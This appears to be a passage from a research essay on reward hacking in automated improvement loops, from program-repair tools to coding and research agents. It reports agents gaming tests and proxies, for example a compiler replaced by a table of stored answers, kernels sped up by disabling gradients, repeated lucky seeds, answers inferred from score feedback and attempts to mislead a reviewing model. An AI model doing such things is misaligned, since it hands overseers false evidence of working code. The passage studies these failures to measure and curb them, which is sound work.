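An improvement loop with incomplete tests can accept wrong changes even when its score has no noise. Researchers encountered this problem before language models existed, in automated program repair, where tools fix bugs without a programmer. A repair tool is a simple improvement loop whose proxy score is the number of tests passed. When correct fixes are hard to find, most of the fixes it accepts can be wrong.

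### Plausible and correct patches

A generate-and-validate repair tool starts with a faulty program and a set of tests, at least one of which fails because of the bug. It looks for suspicious lines, usually ones that run during the failing tests but seldom during the passing ones. It then tries many edits to those lines, called patches, and runs the tests on each patched version. It normally returns the first patch that passes every test.

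Researchers call a patch plausible if it passes the tests. A correct patch also works on inputs that no test covers, and it introduces no new bugs. A plausible but incorrect patch counts as reward hacking, but it isn't always harmful. For example, a patch that fixes the bug for half of all inputs may still be an improvement.

### Repair by deletion

GenProg, an influential early tool, deletes lines and copies in others from elsewhere in the same program. It keeps and recombines the variants that pass more tests. Its developers reported that it fixed 55 of 105 bugs in large open-source programs. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) checked the patches and found correct ones for only two of the 105 bugs.

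Some test scripts were at fault because they checked only that the program finished without reporting an error, not that its output was right. For 37 of the 55 bugs, none of the reported patches produced the right output even on the tests. Of the 110 patches that did produce the right output on the tests, 104 amounted to deleting part of the program. If a bug is in code that the failing test runs and few other tests run, removing that code makes every test pass. It also removes a feature, and some deletions opened security holes.

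Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that can do little except delete code. It found patches that passed the tests for 27 bugs and correct patches for three, compared with 18 and two for GenProg.

They also repaired the scripts, added tests that exposed the bad patches, and ran GenProg again on the same bugs. It produced no patches. GenProg could make hardly any real fixes, so it had not been passing them over in favor of deletions. A later tool called SPR could in principle produce correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, but GenProg could have produced only three of those patches. GenProg therefore started with almost no real fixes left to find, a state that other loops reach late in a run, and it accepted harmful changes when the tests were too weak to reject them.

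### Checking patches with separate tests

*Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) used held-out tests to evaluate patches for buggy homework from a beginners' programming course. Each assignment had two independent sets of tests, one written by the instructor and the other mostly generated by a program. GenProg and RSRepair, a tool that tries single random edits, each made 62,240 attempts to repair 778 of the programs using the instructor's tests. The typical patch that passed all the instructor's tests passed only 75% of the held-out ones.

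More thorough tests led to better patches. The more tests a program already passed, the more likely RSRepair was to break working features, and the "repaired" program was often worse than the original. GenProg showed a slight trend in the opposite direction, but it achieved little overall, even on the better programs. RSRepair's result is partly unavoidable, since an edit to a nearly correct program can break much more than it can fix. An improvement loop faces the same imbalance as its program gets better.

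The programs were short, about 13 to 24 lines in the instructor's versions. The students who fixed their own bugs overfitted to the tests about as much as the tools did.

### Why a wider search can find fewer correct patches

*An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (Long and Rinard, 2016) tested whether allowing more kinds of edit helps when a tool cannot make the right one, using SPR and a related tool, Prophet. It covered 69 of the 105 bugs, leaving out 36 that turned out to be deliberate changes to the programs. Both tools make the same edits, such as adding a condition to an "if" statement, but try them in a different order. SPR follows hand-written rules, while Prophet favors patches that resemble successful human ones.

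Long and Rinard let the tools change the 100, 200, 300 or 2,000 most suspicious statements, with or without a richer set of conditions, and with or without a richer set of replacement values. This gave 16 search spaces for each of the 69 bugs, or 1,104 in total. For 45 of the bugs, no space contained a correct patch. For 15 of the other 24, no space contained more than one correct patch.

Plausible patches, meaning those that pass the tests, were far more often incorrect than correct. With 12 hours per bug, Prophet's standard version found 285 plausible patches for the PHP interpreter, of which 18 were correct, or about one in 16. For the other programs, it found 2,564, of which seven were correct, or about one in 366. PHP had 8,471 tests, while no other program had more than 773.

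The next table covers the 24 bugs that at least one search space could fix. It shows the first patch that passed the tests, since that is the one a tool would normally accept:

| | Bugs with a correct patch in the space | Correct patch first | Incorrect patch first | No patch in 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prophet, standard space | 19 | 15 | 7 | 2 |
| Prophet, widest space | 24 | 6 | 11 | 7 |
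| SPR, standard space | 19 | 11 | 10 | 3 |
| SPR, widest space | 24 | 7 | 9 | 8 |

The wider search space contained correct patches for five more bugs, but Prophet's correct repairs fell from 15 to six. The share of its accepted patches that were incorrect rose from 32% to 65%. For SPR, that share rose less, from 48% to 56%.

Part of the reason is the time it took the tools to test candidates one by one. The widest space contained more than 12 times as many candidates as the standard one. On the PHP bugs, the average position of the first correct patch in Prophet's queue moved back from about 3,500 to 25,000.

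The other reason is that an incorrect patch can come first and block the correct one. Suppose a repair needs a condition that gives the right yes-or-no answer on each of ten tests. If wrong conditions behaved like coin tosses, about one in 1,000 would pass all ten by chance. A search through 50,000 candidates would contain about 49 incorrect patches that pass, and a search through 500,000 would contain about 490, though there might still be only one correct patch. Ten more tests would reduce the 490 to fewer than one. Real conditions are not coin tosses, but the example explains why the problem grows with the number of candidates and shrinks with the number of tests.

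Even PHP's tests were not strong enough to prevent blocking. Giving Prophet the richer conditions, with everything else unchanged, raised the number of PHP bugs where an incorrect patch came first from three to six. It didn't make a correct patch reachable for any more PHP bugs.

Long and Rinard varied the size of the search space but gave every run the same 12-hour limit, so their results don't show that a tool's later proposals are worse than its earlier ones. They are better evidence about what happens when people widen an agent's action surface. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent found new improvements after its action surface grew, whereas Prophet mostly found more wrong patches that passed the tests. This may be partly because the agent chose a few dozen ideas with the help of research papers, while Prophet tested thousands of mechanical edits.

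Knowing what good patches look like helps. In the standard search space, a developer who read up to ten of Prophet's patches for each bug outside PHP would find correct patches for five bugs after reading 45 patches. If the patches were in random order, the developer would read about 76 to find correct ones for two bugs. Language models have learned from far more human code than Prophet did, so their first guesses should be better. But Prophet's advantage over SPR disappeared in the widest search space, so better guesses may not make up for weak tests.

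### How often "solved" issues are wrong

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real issues (bug reports and feature requests) from Python projects. An agent writes a patch without seeing the tests used to evaluate it. Incorrect patches therefore pass because the tests are incomplete, not because the agent kept revising the patches until they passed. A loop that revises patches against the same tests would probably accept more incorrect ones.

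Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined 877 passing patches from three agents. SWE-bench runs only the test files that developers changed when they fixed the issue. When Wang and colleagues also ran each project's other tests, 7.8% of the patches failed. They then had a language model write tests to compare each patch with the human fix, and 29.6% of the patches behaved differently.

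A different patch can still be correct. The researchers inspected 77 of these patches by hand and judged 22 incorrect and four correct. They could not decide about the other 51, mostly because the issue didn't specify the relevant behavior. They estimate from this that 11% of all passing patches were incorrect, not counting the undecided ones. Half of the 22 incorrect patches met the request but broke something else, which makes them harmful changes in the strict sense.

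One of these patches was for SymPy, a mathematics library. In one mode, SymPy rejected ordinary points because it mistakenly treated their coordinates as imaginary numbers. The modern agent made much the same kind of repair as Kali. Its patch switched off the check in that mode, so the library then accepted points that really did have imaginary coordinates.

Other estimates are higher. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a manual review of 251 patches from an older GPT-4-based agent, which found that 12.75% were incorrect but passed the tests. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write subtly incorrect patches that the existing tests accepted, and then to write new tests that would catch them. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 passing patches from the 30 leading agents, or 19.8%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to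 fifth place. The studies used different checks, so the increase from 7.8% to 19.8% doesn't mean that agents got worse.

Stricter tests can also reject good patches. OpenAI has found that the tests developers write for one change can be too strict for judging other solutions. In an example from Yu and colleagues, 25 patches failed because they didn't convert a database password to text, which matters only if the password isn't already text. The issue did not mention such passwords, so calling all 25 patches incorrect is debatable.

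SWE-bench Pro, where the best agent solved 45.9% of the issues, is harder than SWE-bench Verified, but Yu and colleagues could strengthen the tests about as often on both. The harder tasks evidently did not have better tests. This matters for escalation because correct patches become rarer as tasks get harder, while gaps in the tests remain.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, applied a broader standard by asking whether maintainers would merge passing patches into their projects. Maintainers would have rejected about half of them, even after allowing for inconsistency in their decisions. According to The Decoder, four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 AI-written contributions. A maintainer can reject a patch that works, and the agents could not respond to feedback as a human contributor would. The result therefore shows how much the tests leave out, but it doesn't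 measure how often the patches malfunction.

### What happened in a refinement loop

Most open issues have no test to check whether they are solved, so some repair systems write one. In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2026), an agent wrote one patch for each of 449 issues, and another system generated a test from the issue's description. Patches that failed their test went into a loop. In each round, a language model read the error messages and rewrote whichever it judged to be at fault, the patch or the test. The loop kept the new version if it scored higher on a mix of test results and the share of changed lines that the test ran. It stopped when the patch passed or after 15 rounds.

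Ahmed and colleagues then checked the patches with the developers' own tests, which the models had not seen:

| | Passed the generated test | Correct | Incorrect | Incorrect share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at once | 229 | 179 | 50 | 21.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, after the loop | 22 | 8 | 14 | 63.6% |
| GPT-4o, at once | 176 | 118 | 58 | 33.0% |
| GPT-4o, after the loop | 22 | 9 | 13 | 59.1% |

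With Claude, the loop's patches were incorrect about three times as often as patches that passed at once, and with GPT-4o nearly twice as often. The Claude figure is based on only 22 loop patches, so the true share that are incorrect could be between about 43% and 80%, but even 43% would be double the rate for patches that passed at once.

In one case, Django, a web framework, displayed stored data with the wrong kind of quotation marks. The generated test checked only one example, and the loop produced a patch that handled that example correctly but showed an empty placeholder whenever it couldn't convert the data to the standard format. The patch failed the developers' tests, which included such data.

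### Worse patches or harder issues?

The first patch for an easy issue usually passes the tests, so mostly hard issues enter the loop. Patches from the loop could therefore be incorrect more often than those that passed at once, even if iteration did no damage. This difference alone doesn't show that iteration makes patches worse, though it might, since the model keeps changing the code until it fits the test.

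The study's totals suggest that difficulty explains much of the gap. Before the loop, Claude had solved 229 of the 449 issues correctly. Coincidentally, 229 patches also passed the generated test on the first try, and 179 of those (78%) were correct. That leaves only about 50 correct patches among the 220 that entered the loop (23%). Some of those 50 must have entered because the generated test was faulty, so the loop received bad tests as well as hard issues.

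Comparing the same issues before and after the loop is fairer, and by that measure the loop helped slightly. Of the eight correct patches it produced with Claude, seven were newly correct and one had already been correct. Two other patches went from correct to incorrect, for a net gain of five. The number of correct patches should have fallen if iteration mainly spoiled them.

The loop still created a problem for reviewers. Every patch that entered it was failing a test, which warned them that something might be wrong. Fourteen incorrect patches came out passing, so reviewers no longer had that warning. Most of these patches were already incorrect when they entered the loop.

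Ahmed and colleagues tried to prevent this by hiding the test and its error messages from the model. Claude then produced 14 passing patches, of which eight were incorrect. That sample is too small to show an improvement, and the number of correct patches fell from eight to six. More promisingly, incorrect patches tended to contain more lines that the generated test never ran. When the researchers instead gave Claude the developers' tests, 13 of the 223 patches that passed them still broke other features.

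Difficulty alone can produce a large rise in the incorrect share. Suppose half of all issues are easy and half are hard, and that every attempt is independent of the last:

| | Attempt is correct and passes | Attempt is incorrect but passes |
|---|---|---|
| Easy issue | 80% | 2% |
| Hard issue | 1% | 3% |

On the first attempt, 5.8% of the passing patches are incorrect. After ten attempts, nearly all the easy issues are finished, so any later patch that passes is for a hard issue, and 75% of those are incorrect even though the agent hasn't changed. This is why the share of incorrect programs rose with the number of attempts in the experiments of Stroebl and colleagues.

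Difficulty is a confounder for strong escalation, the claim that agents propose worse changes as they iterate. Showing this requires comparing early and late attempts at equally hard problems, which Ahmed and colleagues did not set out to do. In weak escalation, difficulty is the cause. Once a loop has made the easy improvements to a program, the hard ones are left, and the harmful share rises as the share formula predicts. Reviewers should expect more bad changes late in the loop either way, but the remedy differs. If iteration spoiled the patches, restarting the agent could help, whereas if the remaining problems are simply hard, the remedy is better tests or an earlier stop.

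### The limit on trying again

Let *p* be the chance that an attempt is correct and passes the tests, and *f* the chance that it is incorrect but passes. If the agent keeps trying until something passes, the chance that the accepted patch is correct is

*p* / (*p* + *f*),

no matter how many attempts the agent may make. In the example above, this is 98% for easy issues and 25% for hard ones, or 61% on average. Unlimited attempts therefore can't match a better agent that gets 65% right the first time.

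Stroebl and colleagues found such a limit on two collections of short programming tasks. Several weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited computing, mostly because some tasks had poor tests. If an incorrect program does enough harm relative to the benefit of a correct one, the best number of attempts for a weak model is zero. Incorrect programs that passed the tests also tended to be less readable, for instance by ignoring the naming rules in the instructions, so untidy code may be a warning sign.

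The limit disappears if nothing incorrect can pass. A formal proof checker comes close to this, so more attempts can only help there. The formula also assumes that *p* and *f* stay fixed, but an agent in an improvement loop learns from its failures. It may understand the problem better, which raises *p*, or it may work out what the tests fail to check, which raises *f*. To find out which happens, researchers have to compare results on visible and hidden tests during long runs on the same task, as Zhao and colleagues did with SpecBench.

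## Coding agents over a hundred optimization steps

Two studies from Weco AI, the company that develops AIDE, compared coding agents' scores with the actual performance of their programs during long runs. In both, the scores rose far more than the programs improved, and the gap often grew with more steps. But neither study shows that agents' later proposals were worse than their earlier ones, since the gap can also grow when an unchanged agent gets more attempts.

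### Faster kernels that don't speed up training

A GPU kernel is a small program that performs one operation on a graphics processor, such as one step of a neural network's calculations. In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, which Zhao and colleagues later reprinted as an appendix to *SpecBench*, agents used a tree search to try to speed up 43 kernels, with 100 steps for each. After each step, the loop timed the kernel in isolation and used its speedup as the proxy score. The researchers used three leading models of late 2025 and ran every task three times in each set-up.

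They then put the optimized kernels into programs that train whole models, and measured how fast the training ran. The agents never saw this result. They counted a kernel as a case of reward hacking if it ran faster on its own but didn't speed up training, or if the training test failed.

By this definition, 78.5% of the ordinary runs ended in reward hacking. The rate ranged from 70.5% for GPT-5.1-Codex to 84% for Claude Opus 4.5. The difference between the share of tasks with a proxy speedup and the share with a real one grew from 26.4 percentage points at step 10 to 57.8 at step 100.

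Some failures come from real exploits. An agent can make a kernel faster by switching off the gradients, but the kernel is then useless for training, which needs gradients to determine how each of the model's parameters should change. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) describes more blatant cases, in which agents reported speedups of more than 1,000 times without producing a better kernel. In response, the developers added rules against such tricks to every agent's instructions.

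Other failures can happen without the agent gaming the proxy. If an operation takes up 2% of training time, a kernel that runs 1.5 times as fast speeds up training by only 0.7%, which normal timing variation can hide. Noise can also make a kernel look faster on the proxy when it isn't. With a timing error of 1%, the best of 100 equally fast kernels would appear about 2.5% faster than it is. The study's cutoff was exactly 1.0 times the original speed, which leaves no margin for noise in either direction.

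Innocent failures still count as reward hacking. A kernel that leaves training speed unchanged isn't harmful, but the hacking rate doesn't distinguish it from kernels that slow training down or break it. Srikanth and colleagues later used a stricter definition, under which the rate fell from 55% to 32% as AIDE² rewrote its agent.

Zhao and colleagues also gave the agents ten programming-contest problems on topics such as scheduling and packing. The agents received scores on a limited set of examples, and the researchers measured real performance on a larger hidden set. In 44.1% of ordinary runs, the visible score improved but the hidden one did not. The rate may be lower than for kernels because the hidden examples posed the same kind of problem as the visible ones, whereas training puts a kernel to a different use.

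### What the widening gap measures

The rise from 26.4 to 57.8 points is based on the best results so far across many tasks. A task on which the agent has found no speedup can't count as reward hacking. As the run goes on, more tasks show some proxy speedup, so the gap can grow even if each new speedup is as likely to be real as the last.

Suppose that at every step, an agent has a 6% chance of finding its first proxy speedup on a task. Suppose also that 58% of these speedups never carry over to training, no matter when the agent finds them:

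| Step | Tasks with a proxy speedup | Tasks with a real speedup | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46% | 19% | 27 |
| 30 | 84% | 35% | 49 |
| 100 | 99.8% | 42% | 58 |

This imaginary agent never changes, yet its gap grows almost exactly as it did in the study. I chose the two percentages to fit two measurements, so the match is not evidence that the real agents behaved this way.

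 It does mean that the published percentages can't rule out an agent whose proposals stay equally good throughout.

Zhao and colleagues instead suggest that the trend arises because agents find most of the genuine gains early, and the search then increasingly selects exploits. This would be weak escalation, and it is plausible because genuine gains usually run out quickly. One test would be to take only the tasks that already had a proxy speedup at step 10 and check whether their best kernels were less likely to speed up training at step 100 than at step 10.

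A wider gap also doesn't show that real performance fell. If proxy successes rose from 40% to 90% of tasks while real successes rose from 14% to 32%, the gap would grow from 26 to 58 points. It would grow by the same amount if proxy successes rose from 60% to 90% and real successes fell from 34% to 32%. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) therefore recommends reporting the two scores separately, along with how much the gap has changed from its starting value.

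Wahi also distinguishes an agent that adapts to a flawed score from a rule that only selects high scorers from an unchanging source. Selection alone can produce strong results. *The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026) tested agents that write programs to find recurring patterns in DNA. Seven of ten looping set-ups did no better than selecting from independent attempts by the same model, and the best programs from the two methods scored within 0.002 of each other on a held-out benchmark. If kernel agents work similarly, selection could explain much of their gap too.

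Some evidence suggests that adaptation also matters. He et al. tracked the gap within a single task, which was fine-tuning a model to follow instructions, so newly successful tasks could not widen it. The gap still more than tripled between iterations 60 and 300. Part of this increase is unavoidable, because if a fixed share of every gain fails to carry over, the gap grows with the total gain.

Their loop of random edits is a better control. It raised the score only about half as much as the agent did, but improved just as much on separate tests. The loops differed mainly in how they chose edits, so the agent's adaptation to the score probably explains much of its extra gain. This adaptation changed what the agent proposed, but it falls short of strong escalation because the extra gain mostly failed to carry over to the separate tests, rather than causing harm.

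### Thirty programs built from a specification

*SpecBench* (Zhao et al., May 2026) asked agents to build 30 complete programs. The smallest was a parser for a common data format, about 1,500 lines in the reference version, and the largest was an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines.

The visible tests, also called the validation suite, check features separately, while the hidden tests check them in combination. For a database, separate visible tests join two tables, group rows, and filter groups. A hidden test might do all three in one query. The hidden tests are fair because the specification describes people using the program this way and the reference version passes both suites.

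Nearly all the agents' programs passed almost every visible test. One agent's database passed all of the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. The agent had written separate code for each feature, and the grouping code couldn't find columns that came from a join. Nothing suggests that the agent was trying to cheat. Failures of this kind were the most common cause of the gap between visible and hidden test scores.

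Stronger models had smaller gaps, although none reached zero. Stronger and weaker models had nearly the same visible scores, so a team that switched to a cheaper model might not notice how much worse its programs had become.

Hidden tests are less useful for catching deliberate cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents easy opportunities to cheat, such as editing the test files. A language model that judged the agents' work detected clear cases very well, and hidden tests added little. A reviewer checking for cheating should therefore look at the code as well as the gap.

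### Search steps and search designs

Zhao and colleagues measured the gap after every search step. They reported a typical gap, the average of the middle half of runs, and a severe gap, the level that only a tenth of runs exceed. More search did not eliminate either one. For Codex and Claude Code, two commercial coding agents, the typical gap started fairly small and clearly increased later in the search. OpenCode, which ran several other models, had the largest typical gap for most of the run. The severe gaps persisted throughout and often grew.

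A late increase in the gap between visible and hidden test scores is more informative here than in the kernel study. A program that passes 95% of the visible tests can gain at most five more points, so if its gap widens by more than that, it must be failing more hidden tests than before. However, the step-by-step results show only the gap, not the two scores separately, so it is unclear how much of the increase came after the visible scores had leveled off.

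The typical gap rose late in the search with both AIDE's tree search and a single chain of edits. It stayed flatter with Karpathy's design, which retains the best version so far. This may be because no later version can beat a program that passes every visible test, so Karpathy's design keeps that program and the gap stops changing. A single chain keeps editing the program and can break it.

A flat gap can still be a large one, and the final results don't favor any design consistently:

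- **Claude Code** had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points with all three designs.
- **Codex** had its best hidden score with tree search and its largest gap when the loop retained the best version.
- **OpenCode** had its largest gap with tree search, and did better on the hidden tests with the other two designs.

Keeping the best version is a reasonable default for performance. In *FML-bench* (2026), this simple design matched a tree-search agent across 18 machine-learning research tasks.

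### A compiler replaced by a lookup table

The clearest harmful change in *SpecBench* occurred when AIDE selected a table of stored answers over a real compiler. In that run, Codex had to write a C compiler, a task with 46 visible tests and 299 hidden ones. Partway through the search, the agent had a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed about half of the visible tests.

The agent then found a way to avoid compiling anything. It ran the visible test programs through GCC, a standard compiler already on the machine, and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table, indexed by a digital fingerprint of each program's text. The new "compiler" computed the fingerprint of any program it received, looked up the stored output, and produced instructions that printed it.

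| | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine compiler | 53% | 43% | 10 |
| Lookup table | 97% | 0% | 97 |

The switch widened the gap by 87 points, of which 44 came from the better visible score and 43 from the loss of a working compiler. Testing on one new C program would have exposed the problem.

The case is strong evidence for premise 3, about the acceptance rule, but weaker evidence about exhaustion. The genuine compiler still failed 47% of the visible tests, so many improvements remained, although the agent may have found them hard to make. Storing the answers was probably a much easier way to gain 44 points.

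A gap between visible and hidden test scores can also appear without any trick. Zhao and colleagues tested another C compiler, written by Claude Opus 4.6 under human supervision and not optimized for *SpecBench*. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points, compared with a median of 55 points for AIDE's runs on this task. Nearly all of the supervised compiler's failures involved invalid programs that it should have rejected, such as one that passed three numbers to a function that takes two. Its developers had relied on a suite of more than 900 valid programs, which could not reveal this weakness.

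### Larger programs, thinner tests

Severe gaps were more common on larger tasks. For every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, the 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 percentage points. The largest gap was 21 points among tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000.

Program length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Features can interact in difficult ways even in a short program, and some long programs divide neatly into independent parts. Zhao and colleagues think length matters because the number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of features.

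Another reason may be that larger programs had fewer tests per line of code. Tasks under 10,000 lines averaged 53 visible tests for 5,100 lines, or one test per 96 lines. Tasks over 25,000 lines averaged 54 visible tests for 45,600 lines, or one per 844. An agent building a large program therefore got much less feedback on each part of it.

These figures compare different tasks, not early and late stages of the same run, so they don't show that risk escalates. But they suggest it could if an agent keeps adding code while the tests stay the same, because the tests would cover less and less of what the program does.

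### Adding more visible tests

If agents fail when features interact, an obvious remedy is to let them see tests of those interactions. Zhao and colleagues tried this in two stages, first adding some visible tests that combined features, then adding more that were about as difficult as the hidden ones. They kept the hidden suite the same.

When the agent saw combined tests, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, rose by 25 points on the C compiler task, and barely changed on several others. The researchers suggest that extra tests help an agent that can do the work but doesn't know what is missing. When the work is too hard, the agent may struggle to satisfy conflicting demands and damage code that many features share.

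The database result warrants some caution because the hidden suite for that task has only 11 tests, each worth about 9 points. Harder visible tests can also shrink the gap by lowering the visible score, even if the program is no better, so anyone who adds tests to a loop should check that the hidden score rises, not just that the gap narrows. This effect can't explain the compiler result, where the gap widened.

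### Asking the agent to check itself

In the earlier study, Zhao and colleagues also tested "retrospection", in which the agent receives the history of its edits and scores and judges whether it has been reward hacking the benchmark. If it decides that it has, the loop includes a warning in later prompts. The scoring method and the rule for selecting versions stay the same.

The researchers triggered these reviews at random, with a fixed chance after each step, or whenever the agent achieved a new best score. The table shows the share of runs that ended in reward hacking:

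| When the agent reviewed its run | Kernels | Contest problems |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reviewing 15% of steps reduced hacking on kernels by 17 points, but reviewing slightly more or slightly fewer had no benefit. There is no obvious reason self-critique would work only at that frequency, so luck may have played a part. Reviewing each new best score reduced hacking on kernels even more, but on contest problems it raised the hacking rate by almost 21 points. The hacking rate can also fall without the work improving, because an agent that finds fewer proxy speedups has fewer chances to count as hacking.

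He and colleagues got a similarly weak result when they had an agent reflect on its progress at every step. On average, the share of its gains that carried over to separate tests rose only from 44% to 48%.

Telling agents how people will evaluate their work may be more effective. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) describes 12 runs in which agents wrote software to detect and divide up passages in recordings of Quran recitation. The agents stopped memorizing answers after the researchers added a paragraph telling them that the evaluation would use held-out data, though some programs still handled rare events worse than others.

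An outside check that could undo changes worked better than reflection. In another experiment by He and colleagues, the loop ran a separate evaluation every ten iterations and returned to an earlier version if the gap had grown too large. The share of gains that carried over rose from 44% to 67%, while the gain in the loop's own score was about 5% smaller. Because the loop now used the separate evaluation to make decisions, the researchers also measured the result on data that no part of the loop had used, where the share rose from 41% to 62%.

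## Research agents that run for days

AI agents can now work on a research problem for days. They sometimes cheat in ways their developers did not foresee, but there is little evidence that they behave worse as the days pass. In one run, the agents started cheating almost immediately. In an eight-day project to rewrite an agent, the later versions cheated less than the first.

### Nine agents and 800 hours

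Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), gave nine Claude agents an open problem in AI safety: how to train a strong model when the only available labels come from a weaker one. The problem stands in for a future in which people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In the main experiment, the models had to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. The agents tried to maximize

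performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

The teacher's value is the weak model's accuracy, and the student's value is the strong model's accuracy after training without correct labels. The ceiling is the accuracy the strong model would reach if trained with correct labels. If the three values were 60%, 75% and 80%, the agents would have recovered 15 of the 20 percentage points between the teacher and the ceiling, or 0.75 of the gap.

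Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents recovered 0.97 within five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000.

The 0.97 is a proxy score, because the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and saw the result each time. To check how much of the gain was real, the researchers tested two of the agents' methods on math and coding problems, changing only the settings. The best method worked on both, while the other worked only on math. One of the top methods, tried on the production-scale model Claude Sonnet 4, gained half a point, too little to distinguish from noise. The agents had made real progress, but some of it depended on the models and data they had worked with.

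### Hacks that nobody predicted

The agents also raised the score without solving the problem. In an extreme case, an agent tried many random seeds, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next generation. On the math and coding data, agents found patterns that revealed many of the answers, so they didn't need the weak teacher or the strong model's abilities. They also worked out some of the hidden answers from the score feedback.

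Wen and colleagues had put substantial effort into preventing such shortcuts, and none of them predicted these hacks. When they patched the environment, the agents found new hacks. This supports premise 2 of the escalation argument, since the loopholes did not run out even while people were closing them. But it doesn't show that the agents became more willing to cheat, because an agent whose willingness never changed would also use the easiest loophole first and move on to another once someone closed it.

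The timing of the hacks could help separate these explanations, but the researchers list the hacks without saying when they happened. The agents could have been trying many seeds from the first day, or only after they ran out of good ideas.

The shortcuts in the math and coding data were also hard to detect. Methods that relied on them still did well on a second set of problems from the same subject, which the researchers had chosen to differ from the training problems. A held-out evaluation can therefore miss a hack if its data have the same flaw as the training data. Wen and colleagues recommend testing the agents' methods on entirely new datasets.

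Ideas became more complicated as the score rose early on, but their complexity then leveled off while the score continued to improve. The researchers found this pattern in all three of their measures of complexity: the length of the code, the length of a simplified outline of it, and a language model's rating. Complicated methods are harder to review, so this is mildly reassuring about the late part of a long run.

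### Limiting submissions

One response to agents exploiting the feedback from their submissions is to allow fewer submissions. Wen and colleagues found that this suppressed the hacks only at very tight limits, such as about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical limit, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully and still used the same hacks.

This is partly because the inflation from lucky scores shrinks slowly as submissions decrease. Cutting submissions from 1,000 to 100 removes only about a fifth of it.

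A limit on submissions does even less to stop an agent from exploiting patterns in the data, because an agent that has found a pattern can benefit from it with a single submission.

Changing what the agents learn from each submission may work better than counting submissions. Blum and Hardt's Ladder would hide most of the small score differences that an agent needs to infer hidden answers. Like counting submissions, though, it would not help against agents exploiting patterns in the data.

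### A follow-up with tighter controls

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported much less cheating. Teams of five agents looked for ways to correct ten kinds of bad behavior in small language models, including deception and flattery, spending up to 48 hours on each. The teams made about 80% of their progress in the first quarter of a run.

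The agents had fewer opportunities to cheat than in the first study. They handed in a trained model instead of a list of answers, and they never saw the test examples. Before each training run, a separate model read the code and blocked any method that used benchmark data. Each new proposal began in a fresh session, with a file of notes on what the agent had already tried.

After the runs, another model searched the agents' records for cheating and flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of these cases, the agent ran the same method again in the hope of a luckier score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Ten cases involved training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and eight involved attempts to mislead the reviewer. Some cases fell into more than one group. Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky repeat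 of a method that already worked.

It is unclear which of the new controls kept cheating low, or whether the newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, was better behaved. The monitor may also have missed some cases. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection and that a more determined agent might avoid it.

The 2.4% is an average over whole runs, so the rate could have risen or fallen during them. After the start of a run, agents are more likely to repeat a method in the hope of a lucky result, because they first need a method worth repeating. If these repeats became more common late in the runs, the reason could be that agents had more methods worth repeating, that they were short of new ideas, or both.

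Unlike in the first study, the agents' methods grew more complex throughout the runs for all ten kinds of bad behavior, according to a model that rated the agents' written descriptions of them. Later methods also scored higher, but among methods from the same stage of a run, the more complex ones scored little or no better. The two studies used different measures and tasks, so they don't settle whether long runs generally produce more complicated changes.

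### A week against the fence

Chen and colleagues also ran two week-long experiments, each with 12 agents. The agents had to reduce ten kinds of unsafe behavior at once in a larger model, with 32 billion parameters in one experiment and 72 billion in the other. The scoring scale ran from 0 for no improvement to 100 for a perfect result.

A model can look safer by refusing almost everything, so the system rejected any version that had clearly become more likely to refuse harmless requests. Further checks covered abilities such as arithmetic.

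| | 32-billion model | 72-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Best accepted score after two hours | 11.19 | 4.18 |
| After one day | 17.13 | 20.19 |
| After three days | 18.25 | 38.66 |
| After seven days | 21.61 | 38.66 |
| Highest rejected score | 48.02 | 54.42 |

In both experiments, every version that scored higher than the best accepted one refused too many harmless requests. The four highest-scoring versions of the 72-billion-parameter model had also become worse at arithmetic. After their progress stalled, the agents could still raise the score a lot, but only by breaking a constraint.

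Both winning versions ended up right at their limits, much like a walker who goes as far north as a fence allows. Their refusal ratings were slightly too high, and they passed only because their margins of error just reached the limits. The 32-billion-parameter winner had a rating of 1.047 against a limit of 1.024, and the 72-billion-parameter winner had a rating of 1.015 against a limit of 1.005.

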